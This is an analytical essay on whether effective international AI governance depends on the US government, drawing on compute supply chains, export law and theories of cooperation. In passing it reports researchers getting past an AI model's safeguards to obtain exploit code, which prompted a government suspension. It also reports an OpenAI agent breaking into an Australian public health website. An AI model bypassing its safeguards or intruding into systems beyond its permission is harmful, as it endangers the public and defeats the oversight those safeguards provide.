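# Does effective international AI governance depend on the United States government?

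## The argument and what "precondition" means

International AI governance is the agreements, institutions and common rules through which states try to manage the risks of artificial intelligence. Little of it exists so far. The European Union has a law, the AI Act, that sets conditions for AI systems on its market. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the technology's risks and benefits (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treaties that would stop the development of the most dangerous systems exist only as drafts. American companies build many of the most capable systems, so many people who want international limits believe that nothing effective can happen unless the United States government acts.

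A short exchange from spring 2026 contains both that view and the reply to it. ControlAI is a non-profit organisation campaigning in several countries for an international ban on superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. In April its leaders, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, published *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, a plan for briefing lawmakers and advertising to the public in the G7 countries. A reader asked in the comments what share of the organisation's growth should go to the United States, and suggested at least 90%, perhaps more than 100%, which would mean shrinking the work elsewhere.

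ControlAI answered that the United States would get the largest share, including about 60% of the advertising money, but that a ban needs a coalition. It said two or three "extremely motivated" middle powers (states with real economic or technical weight that cannot match the United States or China in AI) could do much to bring one about, even if mostly by motivating the Americans. The reader was unconvinced, answering "US-led or bust", and thought people on Capitol Hill mostly deride even the EU's AI Act. Amadori replied that a foreign example could help without impressing legislators. It could build popular support, or supply the first push, after which the United States might take over the negotiations. The reader asked which country's popular support this meant, and said it had to be that of the United States, where, in the reader's view, voters pay no attention to other countries "except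 for war".

Set out in steps, the reader's argument runs as follows:

1. Effective international limits on advanced AI need action by the United States government.
2. The United States government acts only under domestic pressure.
3. Events abroad, short of war, create little such pressure.
4. Therefore effort belongs inside the United States, on terms that American voters notice.

Any one of steps 1 to 3 can be false while the other two are true. Step 4 requires all three and at least one further premise.

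### Terms

"Advanced AI" in step 1 usually means frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the work of building them. The boundary moves with every new model. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, a June 2026 executive order directs US agencies to develop a confidential benchmark for deciding which models count as frontier models, and the National Security Agency will apply it. Compute is the processing power, mostly specialised chips in data centers, that developers use to train and run these systems.

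Superintelligence has no settled legal definition. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed one in September 2026, in a bill to ban it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), a system qualifies if it exceeds human cognitive ability or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A system might meet the second condition while remaining worse than people at many things, so the scope of any ban depends a good deal on how it defines superintelligence.

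The American government now uses the word differently. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in correspondence, websites and policy documents, though earlier documents are exempt (full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). The order gives the new term the existing statutory definition of AI, which Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes. That definition covers machine-based systems, including spam filters, that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that humans have set.

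Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* warned that this would cause confusion with the researchers' term, and it has. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in November of a new dialogue with China on SI, the Russian state outlet Sputnik added "superintelligence" in brackets in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The talks concern AI in general, as the two governments' announcements show. ChinaTechNews.com printed both in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Their sentences are almost identical, but the White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council calls them an "AI Dialogue".

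Steps 2 to 4 depend on salience, which is how much people think about an issue and how much it affects their choices, not which side they take. A voter may tell a pollster that she favours strict limits on AI, never think about it again, and vote based on the price of petrol. What people say they support, what they think about unprompted and what changes their vote are different things, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. ControlAI's estimate of its chances assumes that superintelligence becomes one of the ten most salient issues in the United States and in two or three other major countries. ControlAI and its critic therefore disagree less about the importance of American opinion than their exchange suggests.

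### Where each step can fail

The claim that limits need American action is most plausible for a treaty that halts development outright. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted such a treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. Because the parties do not trust one another, much of the design concerns how each would check that the others comply. Yet MIRI also argues that the treaty could work without universal membership, provided the coalition controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing, because its members could then detect and deter development elsewhere. This reasoning depends on who controls those resources, so if a group of states without the United States controlled enough of them, step 1 would be false even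 for a halt.

Some writers draw the opposite conclusion from the same American reluctance. *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, from the NUS Asia Research Institute, argues that both superpowers have chosen techno-nationalist competition over cooperation on safety, so it now falls to Europe, Australia, Canada and parts of Asia to build international frameworks. The essay also envisions these middle powers working closely with Silicon Valley. They would then still depend on Americans, but on companies rather than the government, and step 1 is a claim about the government.

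ControlAI accepts a version of step 2, that the government acts only under domestic pressure. Miotti and colleagues write that governments seldom take bold positions unprompted and mostly follow "prevailing social currents". They count among these currents what officials hear from colleagues, advisers and family, and what they read in the press, as well as elections and polls. Officials can also act on their own assessment of a threat. In the June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House praises the removal of regulation and then gives "new national security considerations" as the reason for coordinated action across agencies. The president may have had other reasons too, but the order may be an example of American action that no voters' campaign produced.

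The argument works only if "domestic pressure" means the same thing in steps 2 and 3. If it means pressure from voters, step 3 may well be right, but step 2 is doubtful, since governments do many things that voters never asked for. If it also includes pressure from generals, intelligence agencies, party donors and the heads of AI companies, step 2 becomes almost certain, but step 3 becomes weak, because following foreign events is part of these people's work. It is not obvious that any single meaning makes both steps true.

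Step 3 can also fail on its own, because a foreign initiative might reach American lawmakers directly rather than through the electorate. Miotti, who heads ControlAI, says its staff began their work in the United States, Canada and Germany by pointing to the dozens of British lawmakers who already recognised the danger. He says each country's support makes the next country's lawmakers slightly easier to win over, and he calls the effect slight even though he has every reason to put it high. According to Amadori, more than 70 British politicians have since called on their Prime Minister to lead an agreement prohibiting superintelligence. That doesn't show whether anyone in Congress has changed position as a result.

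### Necessary, sufficient and most useful

A precondition is something a result cannot happen without, though it may not be enough by itself. Suppose Congress passed the Sanders–Casar bill, which faces long odds. The United States would then ban superintelligence at home and pause advanced development until a new federal department had set rules. American policy would also turn towards international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls, as ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes. Few governments could do more, but developers in other countries could still carry on until their own governments joined or their chips ran out. Even this much American action would therefore not be sufficient.

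The more common mistake is to confuse what is necessary with what is merely most useful. ControlAI's critic did this within a few lines. When asked whether middle powers could form a coalition by themselves, the critic said this was not impossible and was "not a bad Plan C", but not a serious Plan A or B, because the United States was "just so much more important". The critic also accepted that the United States and China might lead together. These are claims about how useful US leadership would be, whereas "US-led or bust" means that it is necessary.

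A little notation keeps the two apart. Let *U* stand for the United States acting and *S* for the success of the agreement.

- American action is necessary if P(*S* | not *U*) = 0, that is, if the chance of success without it is nil.
- It is sufficient if P(*S* | *U*) = 1.
- It is the most useful single contribution if the gap between P(*S* | *U*) and P(*S* | not *U*) is wider than the same gap for any other state.

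Suppose an agreement has a 30% chance of succeeding with the United States and a 5% chance without it (both figures are invented). American action would make success six times as likely, but it would not be a precondition, because the agreement could succeed without it. Someone who could not influence Washington would still have good reason to pursue an agreement without the United States.

Strict necessity does not deliver step 4 either. If success without the United States is impossible, the overall chance is a product:

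P(*S*) = P(*U*) × P(*S* | *U*)

Campaigns inside the United States aim to raise the first factor, P(*U*). Work abroad can raise the second, P(*S* | *U*), by bringing in states whose absence would wreck the agreement, and it can also raise the first if a foreign initiative influences Washington. Suppose P(*U*) is 0.2 and P(*S* | *U*) is 0.3, so the chance of success is 6%. Raising P(*U*) to 0.25 would increase that to 7.5%, while raising P(*S* | *U*) to 0.4 would increase it to 8%. Which is the better use of money depends on what each costs. ControlAI thinks that, because advertising is cheaper outside the United States, the 40% of its advertising budget left for other countries could roughly match the American result across three other G7 members. This forecast comes from the organisation that would spend the money, and it is about reaching people, which is much easier than getting governments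 to sign treaties. Still, step 4 requires this kind of comparison, and steps 1 to 3 do not provide it.

Step 4 ends with "on terms that American voters notice", which also assumes that the terms voters notice are the ones that would produce the desired treaty. That may be true, but someone has to show it. Tom's Hardware reports that higher electricity bills and noise from data centers have driven most of the American protests against AI infrastructure in 2026. A campaign on those terms could well win limits on data centers without affecting the development of superintelligence. ControlAI holds that vague dislike of AI leads to half-measures, and it campaigns only on the risk of extinction.

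### Three degrees of action and four aims

"Action" can mean at least three things: acquiescence (not obstructing an agreement that others make), participation (joining it) or leadership (initiating it). The slogan "US-led" requires leadership. In Amadori's reply, the United States comes in later and takes over the negotiations, so the two positions disagree about who must begin, but hardly at all about whether the United States must eventually take part. The word "precondition" obscures this because it implies something that must come first, while a state's signature can be indispensable even if it comes last.

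"Effective" is just as loose until one says what the agreement is for. Four aims cover most of what governments and campaigners have proposed:

- **Incident warnings.** Governments tell one another promptly about serious AI incidents. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for this.
- **Shared safety tests.** Governments use common methods to examine models before release. Bessent expects the two countries to exchange best practices for such testing, according to Sputnik.
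- **Market rules.** A government sets conditions that AI products must meet before companies may sell or use them in its territory, as the EU does.
- **A halt.** States enforce a stop to the development of AI beyond a stated level, temporarily or for good, as in the MIRI draft.

The United States already treats the aims of AI governance differently, refusing to take part in global regulation while becoming a founding party to a warning system. On 22 September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI" (Global News, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*). Three days later the White House announced the incident channel with China. In November, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Trump again opposed "any form of globalist regulation", while Bessent said that Trump and Xi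 Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Pairing each of the four aims with each of the three degrees of American action gives twelve questions. Each question in the table is worded so that "yes" means that degree of action is a precondition for that aim.

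| Aim | Acquiescence | Participation | Leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Could the United States stop other states from warning one another? | Are warnings useless without American reports? | Does a channel come about only if the United States proposes it? |
| Shared safety tests | Could the United States keep other states from testing the models that matter? | Do common tests fail if American agencies do not use them? | Do common methods come about only if American agencies develop them first? |
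| Market rules | Could American pressure make other governments drop their rules? | Do the rules fail unless the United States adopts them too? | Do other governments legislate only after the United States has? |
| A halt | Could the United States defeat a halt by working against it? | Does a halt fail while the United States stays outside? | Do other states agree to a halt only if the United States proposes it? |

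The cells in a row are connected. An aim that needs American leadership normally needs American participation too, although a state occasionally initiates a treaty and then stays out of it. An aim that can be achieved despite American obstruction needs neither leadership nor participation. "The United States must act" might therefore be true in all three columns for one aim and in none for another.

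As the participation column shows, a warning system depends less on the United States than a halt does. An OpenAI agent broke into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and the breach became public that September, according to Global News. Australian officials who discovered such a breach could send Canada or Japan a useful warning the same day without American help. The warning would be more useful with OpenAI's own records attached, so American participation would improve the system but is not a precondition for it. If the United States stayed out of a halt, however, OpenAI could keep training its next model no matter how many other states had signed, unless the signatories could cut off its supply of chips.

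## What the United States controls in the making of advanced AI

A government can stop an AI developer by ordering it to stop or by cutting off its supplies. The United States can give orders to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta because they are American companies. Its ability to cut off developers elsewhere depends on who makes and owns the world's compute, and on how far American law applies to the foreign firms that do. Step 1 of the argument, that effective limits need action by the US government, is most convincing where the United States has the most control over developers or their supplies.

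### The supply chain

Nearly all the companies that train frontier models are in the United States and China. As of August 2026, the two countries account for almost all of the estimated training compute of notable AI models, according to Poleg's breakdown by country. But China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI.

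A country's share of AI compute can mean the chips located there, the chips its companies own or the chips its developers use. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI. Its median estimate is that smugglers had by then brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median figure would be roughly a third of the compute in China.

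Use is the hardest of these to measure. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* points out that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on, and American rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips in data centers outside China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gave the United States about 75% and China 15%, but those are shares of the performance of 500 large systems, so the lower figures for 2026 do not show that either country has lost ground.

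Because so many developers rent compute, the owners of large data centers have considerable power over them, and the largest owners are American. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

American companies also design most of the chips. According to Stanford HAI (2026), Nvidia accounts for over 60% of total AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. But none of the three manufactures its own chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. It buys its most advanced lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands, the only company that makes them. These machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. High-bandwidth memory, which is built in stacks beside the processor and feeds it data, comes almost entirely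 from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Steps like these are chokepoints because they have so few suppliers that those suppliers could cut off everyone further down the chain.

| Step | Who controls it | What the US government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | American companies, followed by Chinese ones | Give orders to the American companies |
| Data-center compute | 72% in the United States, about 10% in China | Regulate data centers on its territory |
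| Cloud services | Five American companies own 71% of AI compute, some of which they keep for their own use | Regulate these companies, including what they rent to foreigners |
| Chip design | Nvidia (over 60% of compute), then Google and Amazon | Require licences for exports |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC in Taiwan, for almost every leading AI chip | Restrict TSMC's customers through the American technology it uses |
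| Lithography | ASML in the Netherlands, for all EUV machines | Press the Dutch government to refuse licences |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States | Give orders to Micron and restrict the other two through export rules |

American power is thus direct at the top of the chain and indirect at the bottom, where it works through foreign companies and governments.

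Control over new chips matters more than the shares of existing compute suggest, because most compute is new. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the total stock grows at the same rate, 60% of it (1 − 1/2.5) is less than a year old. A country that lost access to new chips and made none of its own would keep its existing chips, but its share of the world's compute would fall by more than half within a year.

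### How American law reaches abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports under a body of rules called the Export Administration Regulations. American influence over foreign trade in chips extends outwards in four stages:

1. BIS can require a licence for goods leaving the United States, depending on the product, the destination, the buyer or the intended use.
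2. The requirement stays with American goods when a foreign owner ships them on to another country. It also covers foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts.
3. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can require a licence for goods that a foreign company makes abroad without any American parts. It is enough that specified American technology or software went into the product, or that the factory relies on equipment derived from such technology. Almost every advanced chip factory does.
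4. Where the rules reach too little, or would offend an ally too much, Washington presses the other government to adopt controls of its own.

Nvidia's H200 illustrates the third stage. Nvidia designs the chip in California and TSMC makes it in Taiwan, so a shipment could go straight to China without entering the United States. BIS can still require a licence, because the chip is a product of American technology. In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China, and in January BIS began to consider licences case by case. IFP, an American think tank, estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the new rule could permit the export of up to a million chips. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, exporting three million chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI compute than it could produce for itself until at least 2028.

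Washington has used the rule and diplomatic pressure together. In 2020 BIS extended the rule to foreign-made chips designed by Huawei, the Chinese technology company. TSMC then stopped supplying Huawei. BIS applied the rule to advanced AI chips bound for China generally in 2022, and to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, which restricted what Samsung and SK Hynix could sell there. Washington relied more on persuasion to restrict lithography equipment. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has withheld the licence ASML would need to send EUV machines to China. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan also introduced licences for some less advanced chipmaking equipment. When BIS widened its own equipment rules in December 2024, it exempted goods from those two countries but not from South Korea or Taiwan.

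US export controls can be evaded. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. The controls also depend on the cooperation of foreign companies that have their own chokepoints, which their governments might one day use against the United States.

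### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export law to the use of an AI model, which Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called unprecedented. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The administration said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

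On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could have access to either model, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in statute. It argued that a narrow way round the safeguards did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users.

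Lutnick partly relented on 26 June, letting over 100 American companies and federal agencies, along with their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In his letter that day, quoted by Axios, he reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements" if circumstances changed. He wrote again on 30 June that a licence was "no longer required" for either Mythos 5 or Fable 5 (Cyber Security News, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

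By then the company had trained a new filter that it said blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work with official testers, and computing power for the government's research.

The legal basis was thin. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use to tell a single company in confidence that it now needs a licence. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in specified countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality and named no such use. It also cited a statute that permits interim controls on emerging technology.

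The larger difficulty is whether answering a user's question counts as an export. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But a user of Fable never receives the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained system. BIS had earlier written that potential access to technology is not a release, and it had classed cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The government's best reply may be that a rival could use distillation, which means sending a model huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. According to the essay, this is probably not enough, because finished software can also be reverse-engineered with effort, yet the regulations expressly exclude it from the definition of a deemed export.

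Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, confirmed to a House committee in July that the department had not consulted other agencies before acting and said the law did not require it to do so, according to S&P Global (2026).

For step 1, the speed matters most. With one letter, the United States government took Fable away from users in every country on the day the letter arrived, without a new law or any ally's consent. No other government could have done this to an American company. But the order restricted use, not training, so Anthropic could still build a successor. It also worked only because Fable ran on servers that Anthropic and its American partners controlled.

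It is unclear how much capability the ban removed. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese company, could identify the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. But Anthropic had an interest in this finding because it wanted its product back, and the finding covers only those vulnerabilities. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. If so, foreign defenders who had been using it lost a capability they could not get elsewhere.

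### How much compute a limit would cover

The location figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the world's AI compute different coalitions could cover. The estimate assumes that the United States has 72%, China 10% and all other countries the remaining 18%, and that each member state applies the limit to every chip on its territory. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents (one unit is the computing power of one H100 chip). Multiplying that total by the share outside a coalition gives a rough figure for the compute its limit would miss.

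| States applying the limit | Share of AI compute covered | Compute outside the limit (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Every state except the United States | 28% | 12.3 million |
| The United States alone | 72% | 4.8 million |
| The United States and China | 82% | 3.1 million |

The totals and the shares come from different datasets, so the last column is only illustrative. American companies also own data centers abroad, so a limit that applied to them everywhere would cover somewhat more than 72%.

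These figures cover all AI compute, much of which the leading developers do not use, as Epoch AI notes. Poleg's figures for training compute are closer to what a halt would restrict. By those figures, a limit adopted by the United States and China would cover nearly all training compute, while a limit adopted by every state except the United States would cover little more than China's share.

Even the widest coverage in the table leaves 3.1 million H100-equivalents outside. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. At the higher figure, the chips outside would be enough for about 30 training runs at once. They would be hard to assemble, because they belong to many owners in many countries who use them for other things. Still, a coalition could not rely on its share of the chips alone. It would have to track the chips outside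 its borders and control the supply of new ones.

If the United States did not join a halt, nearly all the data centers that the leading American developers use would fall outside the halt's limit on compute, so American participation looks close to necessary.

### Chinese chips, open weights and cheaper training

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, raised the possibility that the United States could control frontier AI development through domestic regulation, without an international agreement, "at least in the short term". It could do so if strict export controls on chips and very strong security around model weights preserved the American lead. Two years later, both conditions look doubtful. The United States has licensed chips to China that it once withheld, and Chinese companies have begun to train models on their own chips.

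Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. The 2028 estimate rests on Epoch AI's projections that Nvidia will have about 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and get about nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Epoch AI also reports that Chinese chips come with unreliable, poorly documented software and that Chinese developers prefer Western chips when they can get them.

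A country far behind in total output can still train a large model. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on the company's own chips, holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, but within the range that Barnett gives for training a frontier model. The Chinese company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats the claim's technical plausibility as an open question. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also reports that Chinese chips are starting to power training runs. American export controls can therefore make Chinese development slower and more expensive, but halting it would require a decision by the Chinese government.

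Neither kind of control works on open-weight models once their developers have published the weights for anyone to download. The weights of the largest take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. A frontier model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on only a few. Lutnick's letter could not have recalled an open-weight model, because the copies would have been on other people's machines, and the export regulations exempt software that its makers have already distributed widely. An American limit on training would still prevent the release of new American models above the limit, but it would not affect those already released.

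Better training methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. According to Barnett, estimates of this reduction range from 3 to 60 times a year. If a particular level takes 100,000 chips today, then in two years it would take about 11,000 at the slow rate and 28 at the fast rate. That range is too wide to plan a control regime around, but even at the slow rate, a medium-sized cloud provider could do training that had been limited to a few giant companies. A halt at a fixed level of capability would have to cover smaller and smaller clusters, unless governments also restricted the research that makes training more efficient.

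### The argument of *The Closing Window*

Barnett, who works at MIRI, combines these trends into one argument in a paper published in August 2026. He argues that a government that one day decides to restrain AI will need to know where the chips are and will need a level of training compute below which models are safe, and that both become harder to secure with time. The paper describes fifteen ways governments could lose the option to restrain AI, and rates how easily they could undo each one.

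Barnett rates five developments as almost impossible to reverse: continued progress in training methods, new and more efficient approaches to AI, and the development, release or autonomous spread of a catastrophically dangerous model. Nobody could prove to a rival government that they had deleted every copy of such a model. He rates four others as reversible, and three of these are political: states refusing inspections, a lack of deterrence, and the influence of AI companies. Even if a government later agreed to inspections, engineers would still know how to use an efficient training method. Delay is therefore more harmful than a deadlock over a treaty usually is, because the treaty that governments eventually sign may no longer be enforceable.

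The ratings are one researcher's judgement. Barnett concedes that nobody knows where the points of no return lie, or how much spread of hardware would be too much, and concludes that governments should act early. A sceptic could instead conclude that, without a measurable threshold, nobody can tell whether the window closes in two years or twenty. But the recommendations do not depend much on the date. Barnett wants governments to track chips, keep chipmaking equipment away from countries unlikely to accept inspections, steer small buyers towards cloud services and develop ways to monitor what chips are doing. He considers these measures a small burden compared with losing the option.

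Some of these measures require the United States government. Most of the world's chips are on American soil, and only the United States can order an inventory of those. Other governments can carry out some of the measures themselves. The Netherlands and Japan decide which chipmaking machines they export, and any government can count the chips on its own territory. Like MIRI's draft treaty, the paper builds on an agreement between the United States and China, and it warns that such an agreement will become harder to reach as AI development spreads to more countries. That is a reason to want American leadership soon, but the paper offers no evidence that other states would have to wait for it.

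### A power to block, but not a duty to go first

American control over compute shows most clearly that the United States could block an international agreement to halt AI development. If the government opposed a halt, it could let its companies continue, which on the figures above would leave at least 72% of the world's compute outside the agreement. The United States could also use its control to enforce an agreement. The Fable order showed that Washington can make an American company comply within hours. It can also deny advanced chips to a holdout, a state that stays outside an agreement and could defeat its purpose, but it would need TSMC, ASML and the Korean memory makers to cooperate.

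Shares of compute do not determine who has to sign first. An agreement would cover 28% of compute if every state but the United States had signed, and 72% if only the United States had. Coverage would reach 100% once all had joined, so the order affects only how well the agreement works in the meantime. An early agreement without the United States would restrain little frontier training, but it could still settle definitions, inspection methods and an inventory of chips before Washington joined. Whether governments would do that work without an American commitment is a question about diplomacy that cannot be settled from shares of compute.

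## International agreements with and without the United States

Governments have made important agreements under American leadership and others that the United States refused to join. Some of the agreements without the United States changed what states do, which suggests that step 1 of the argument does not hold for international limits in general. Whether an AI agreement could do the same depends on why those agreements worked.

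### The theory that cooperation needs a leader

The general version of step 1 comes from the study of the world economy. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that the 1930s Depression was so deep because no country was both able and willing to stabilize the system. He concluded that "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer" (quoted in *A Really Big Question*, Cohen 2008). Other scholars developed this into hegemonic stability theory, which holds that states cooperate reliably only under one dominant power, the hegemon. They based it mainly on two periods of open trade, under Britain in the late nineteenth century and under the United States in the mid-twentieth.

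The reasoning depends on the idea of a public good, such as an intact ozone layer, which benefits even those who did not pay for it. Each state has a reason to leave the cost to others, and there is no world government to tax those that do. But a very large state may gain so much that it pays anyway. The economist Scott Barrett (not the Barnett of MIRI) sets out the condition in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). If the benefit to the country that gains most exceeds the cost of the good, the good will probably be provided, perhaps at that country's sole expense. If that country's benefit is less than the cost but the combined benefit to all countries is greater, several countries have to contribute.

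Suppose, using invented figures, that a good costs 10 and would be worth 8 to the United States and 3 to each of five other countries. No country would pay for it alone, but the other five would gain 15 together, so they could supply it without American help. American leadership is necessary only if the other countries' combined gains are less than the cost, or if the good requires something only the United States can provide.

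A country that would gain a lot from an international effort will not necessarily lead it. The campaign to eradicate smallpox began with a Soviet proposal in 1958. According to Barrett's chapter, it received about $100 million in international aid over roughly ten years, and its success saved the United States about $150 million every year. On those figures, the United States could have provided all the aid and recovered the money within a year. Yet voluntary contributions only trickled in, even when the disease survived only in the Horn of Africa. Barrett argues that governments did not understand how much they stood to gain.

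Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, separated a benevolent version of the theory, in which the dominant state provides the public good itself, from a coercive version, in which it makes others contribute. He rejected the assumption in both versions that states cannot act collectively without a hegemon, because a few middling states can cooperate if each knows that the arrangement would collapse without its participation. Keohane, in *After Hegemony*, agreed that cooperation is hard to organise but warned against fatalism. Through international institutions, governments learn about one another and deal with one another for years, so a state that cheats can expect to suffer for it later. A hegemon may be needed to found such institutions, but they can outlast its dominance. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* proposes that a few great powers could together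 act as a "group hegemon" if they had an institution to organise them.

Small groups can also enforce their agreements more easily. Barrett gives the example of a deal between the United States and Canada to clean up the Great Lakes. Each country can credibly threaten to resume polluting if the other does, because it has no reason to bear the cost alone. In a large group, members who resumed polluting to punish one defector would harm all the others, so the defector need not take the threat seriously. When the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, the other countries went ahead without it.

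### What a halt, a standard and a warning channel each require

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett sorts global public goods by how states' contributions combine. Slowing climate change depends on total effort, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. For other goods, the best single effort is enough. Anomaly's (2009) review of the book mentions a missile system for diverting an asteroid, which one country could build for everyone. Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest participant, because the disease can spread again from any country where it survives. Mutual restraint covers activities that each state would like to continue, although all would be better off if everyone stopped. Barrett treats common standards separately, because states often have their own reasons to follow a standard once others use it.

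A halt to AI development requires mutual restraint, because each government might prefer that the others stop while its own companies carry on. It also depends on the weakest participant, because a superintelligence built in one country could endanger all the rest. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused with no enforcement elsewhere, they think the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Only states that can train such systems matter to a halt. Anomaly observes that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to affect the climate, and a country without large data centers is in a similar position, at least until training becomes much cheaper.

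How much enforcement a halt to superintelligence development needs depends on what governments believe. A government that expects a superintelligence to destroy its own makers gains nothing by cheating. Its position is similar to that of the last country with smallpox, which had a strong reason to eliminate the disease because it could then stop vaccinating. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) contrasts such a superintelligence with nuclear weapons, which give their owner an advantage. But a government that expects to control a superintelligence and use it to dominate its rivals would gain a great deal by cheating, and would join a halt only if others could detect and punish cheating.

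A safety standard can spread with less enforcement. Early agreements on oil pollution limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, where nobody monitored them. In the 1970s governments began to require separate tanks for ballast water, which port inspectors could easily check. Tankers need access to many ports, so once enough ports required the new tanks, almost every shipowner had to fit them. According to the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, by late 2003 the parties to the convention requiring these tanks accounted for almost 97% of the world's shipping tonnage. The United States had pushed for these rules, but any group of states with enough ports could have used the same method.

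AI companies would find it easier than shipowners to avoid such a standard, because a ship has the same tanks in every port, while a developer can sell a tested model in Europe and an untested one elsewhere. A safety standard for a few large markets might therefore protect only the people in those markets. It would protect more people if companies found two versions too expensive, or if the tests took place during training.

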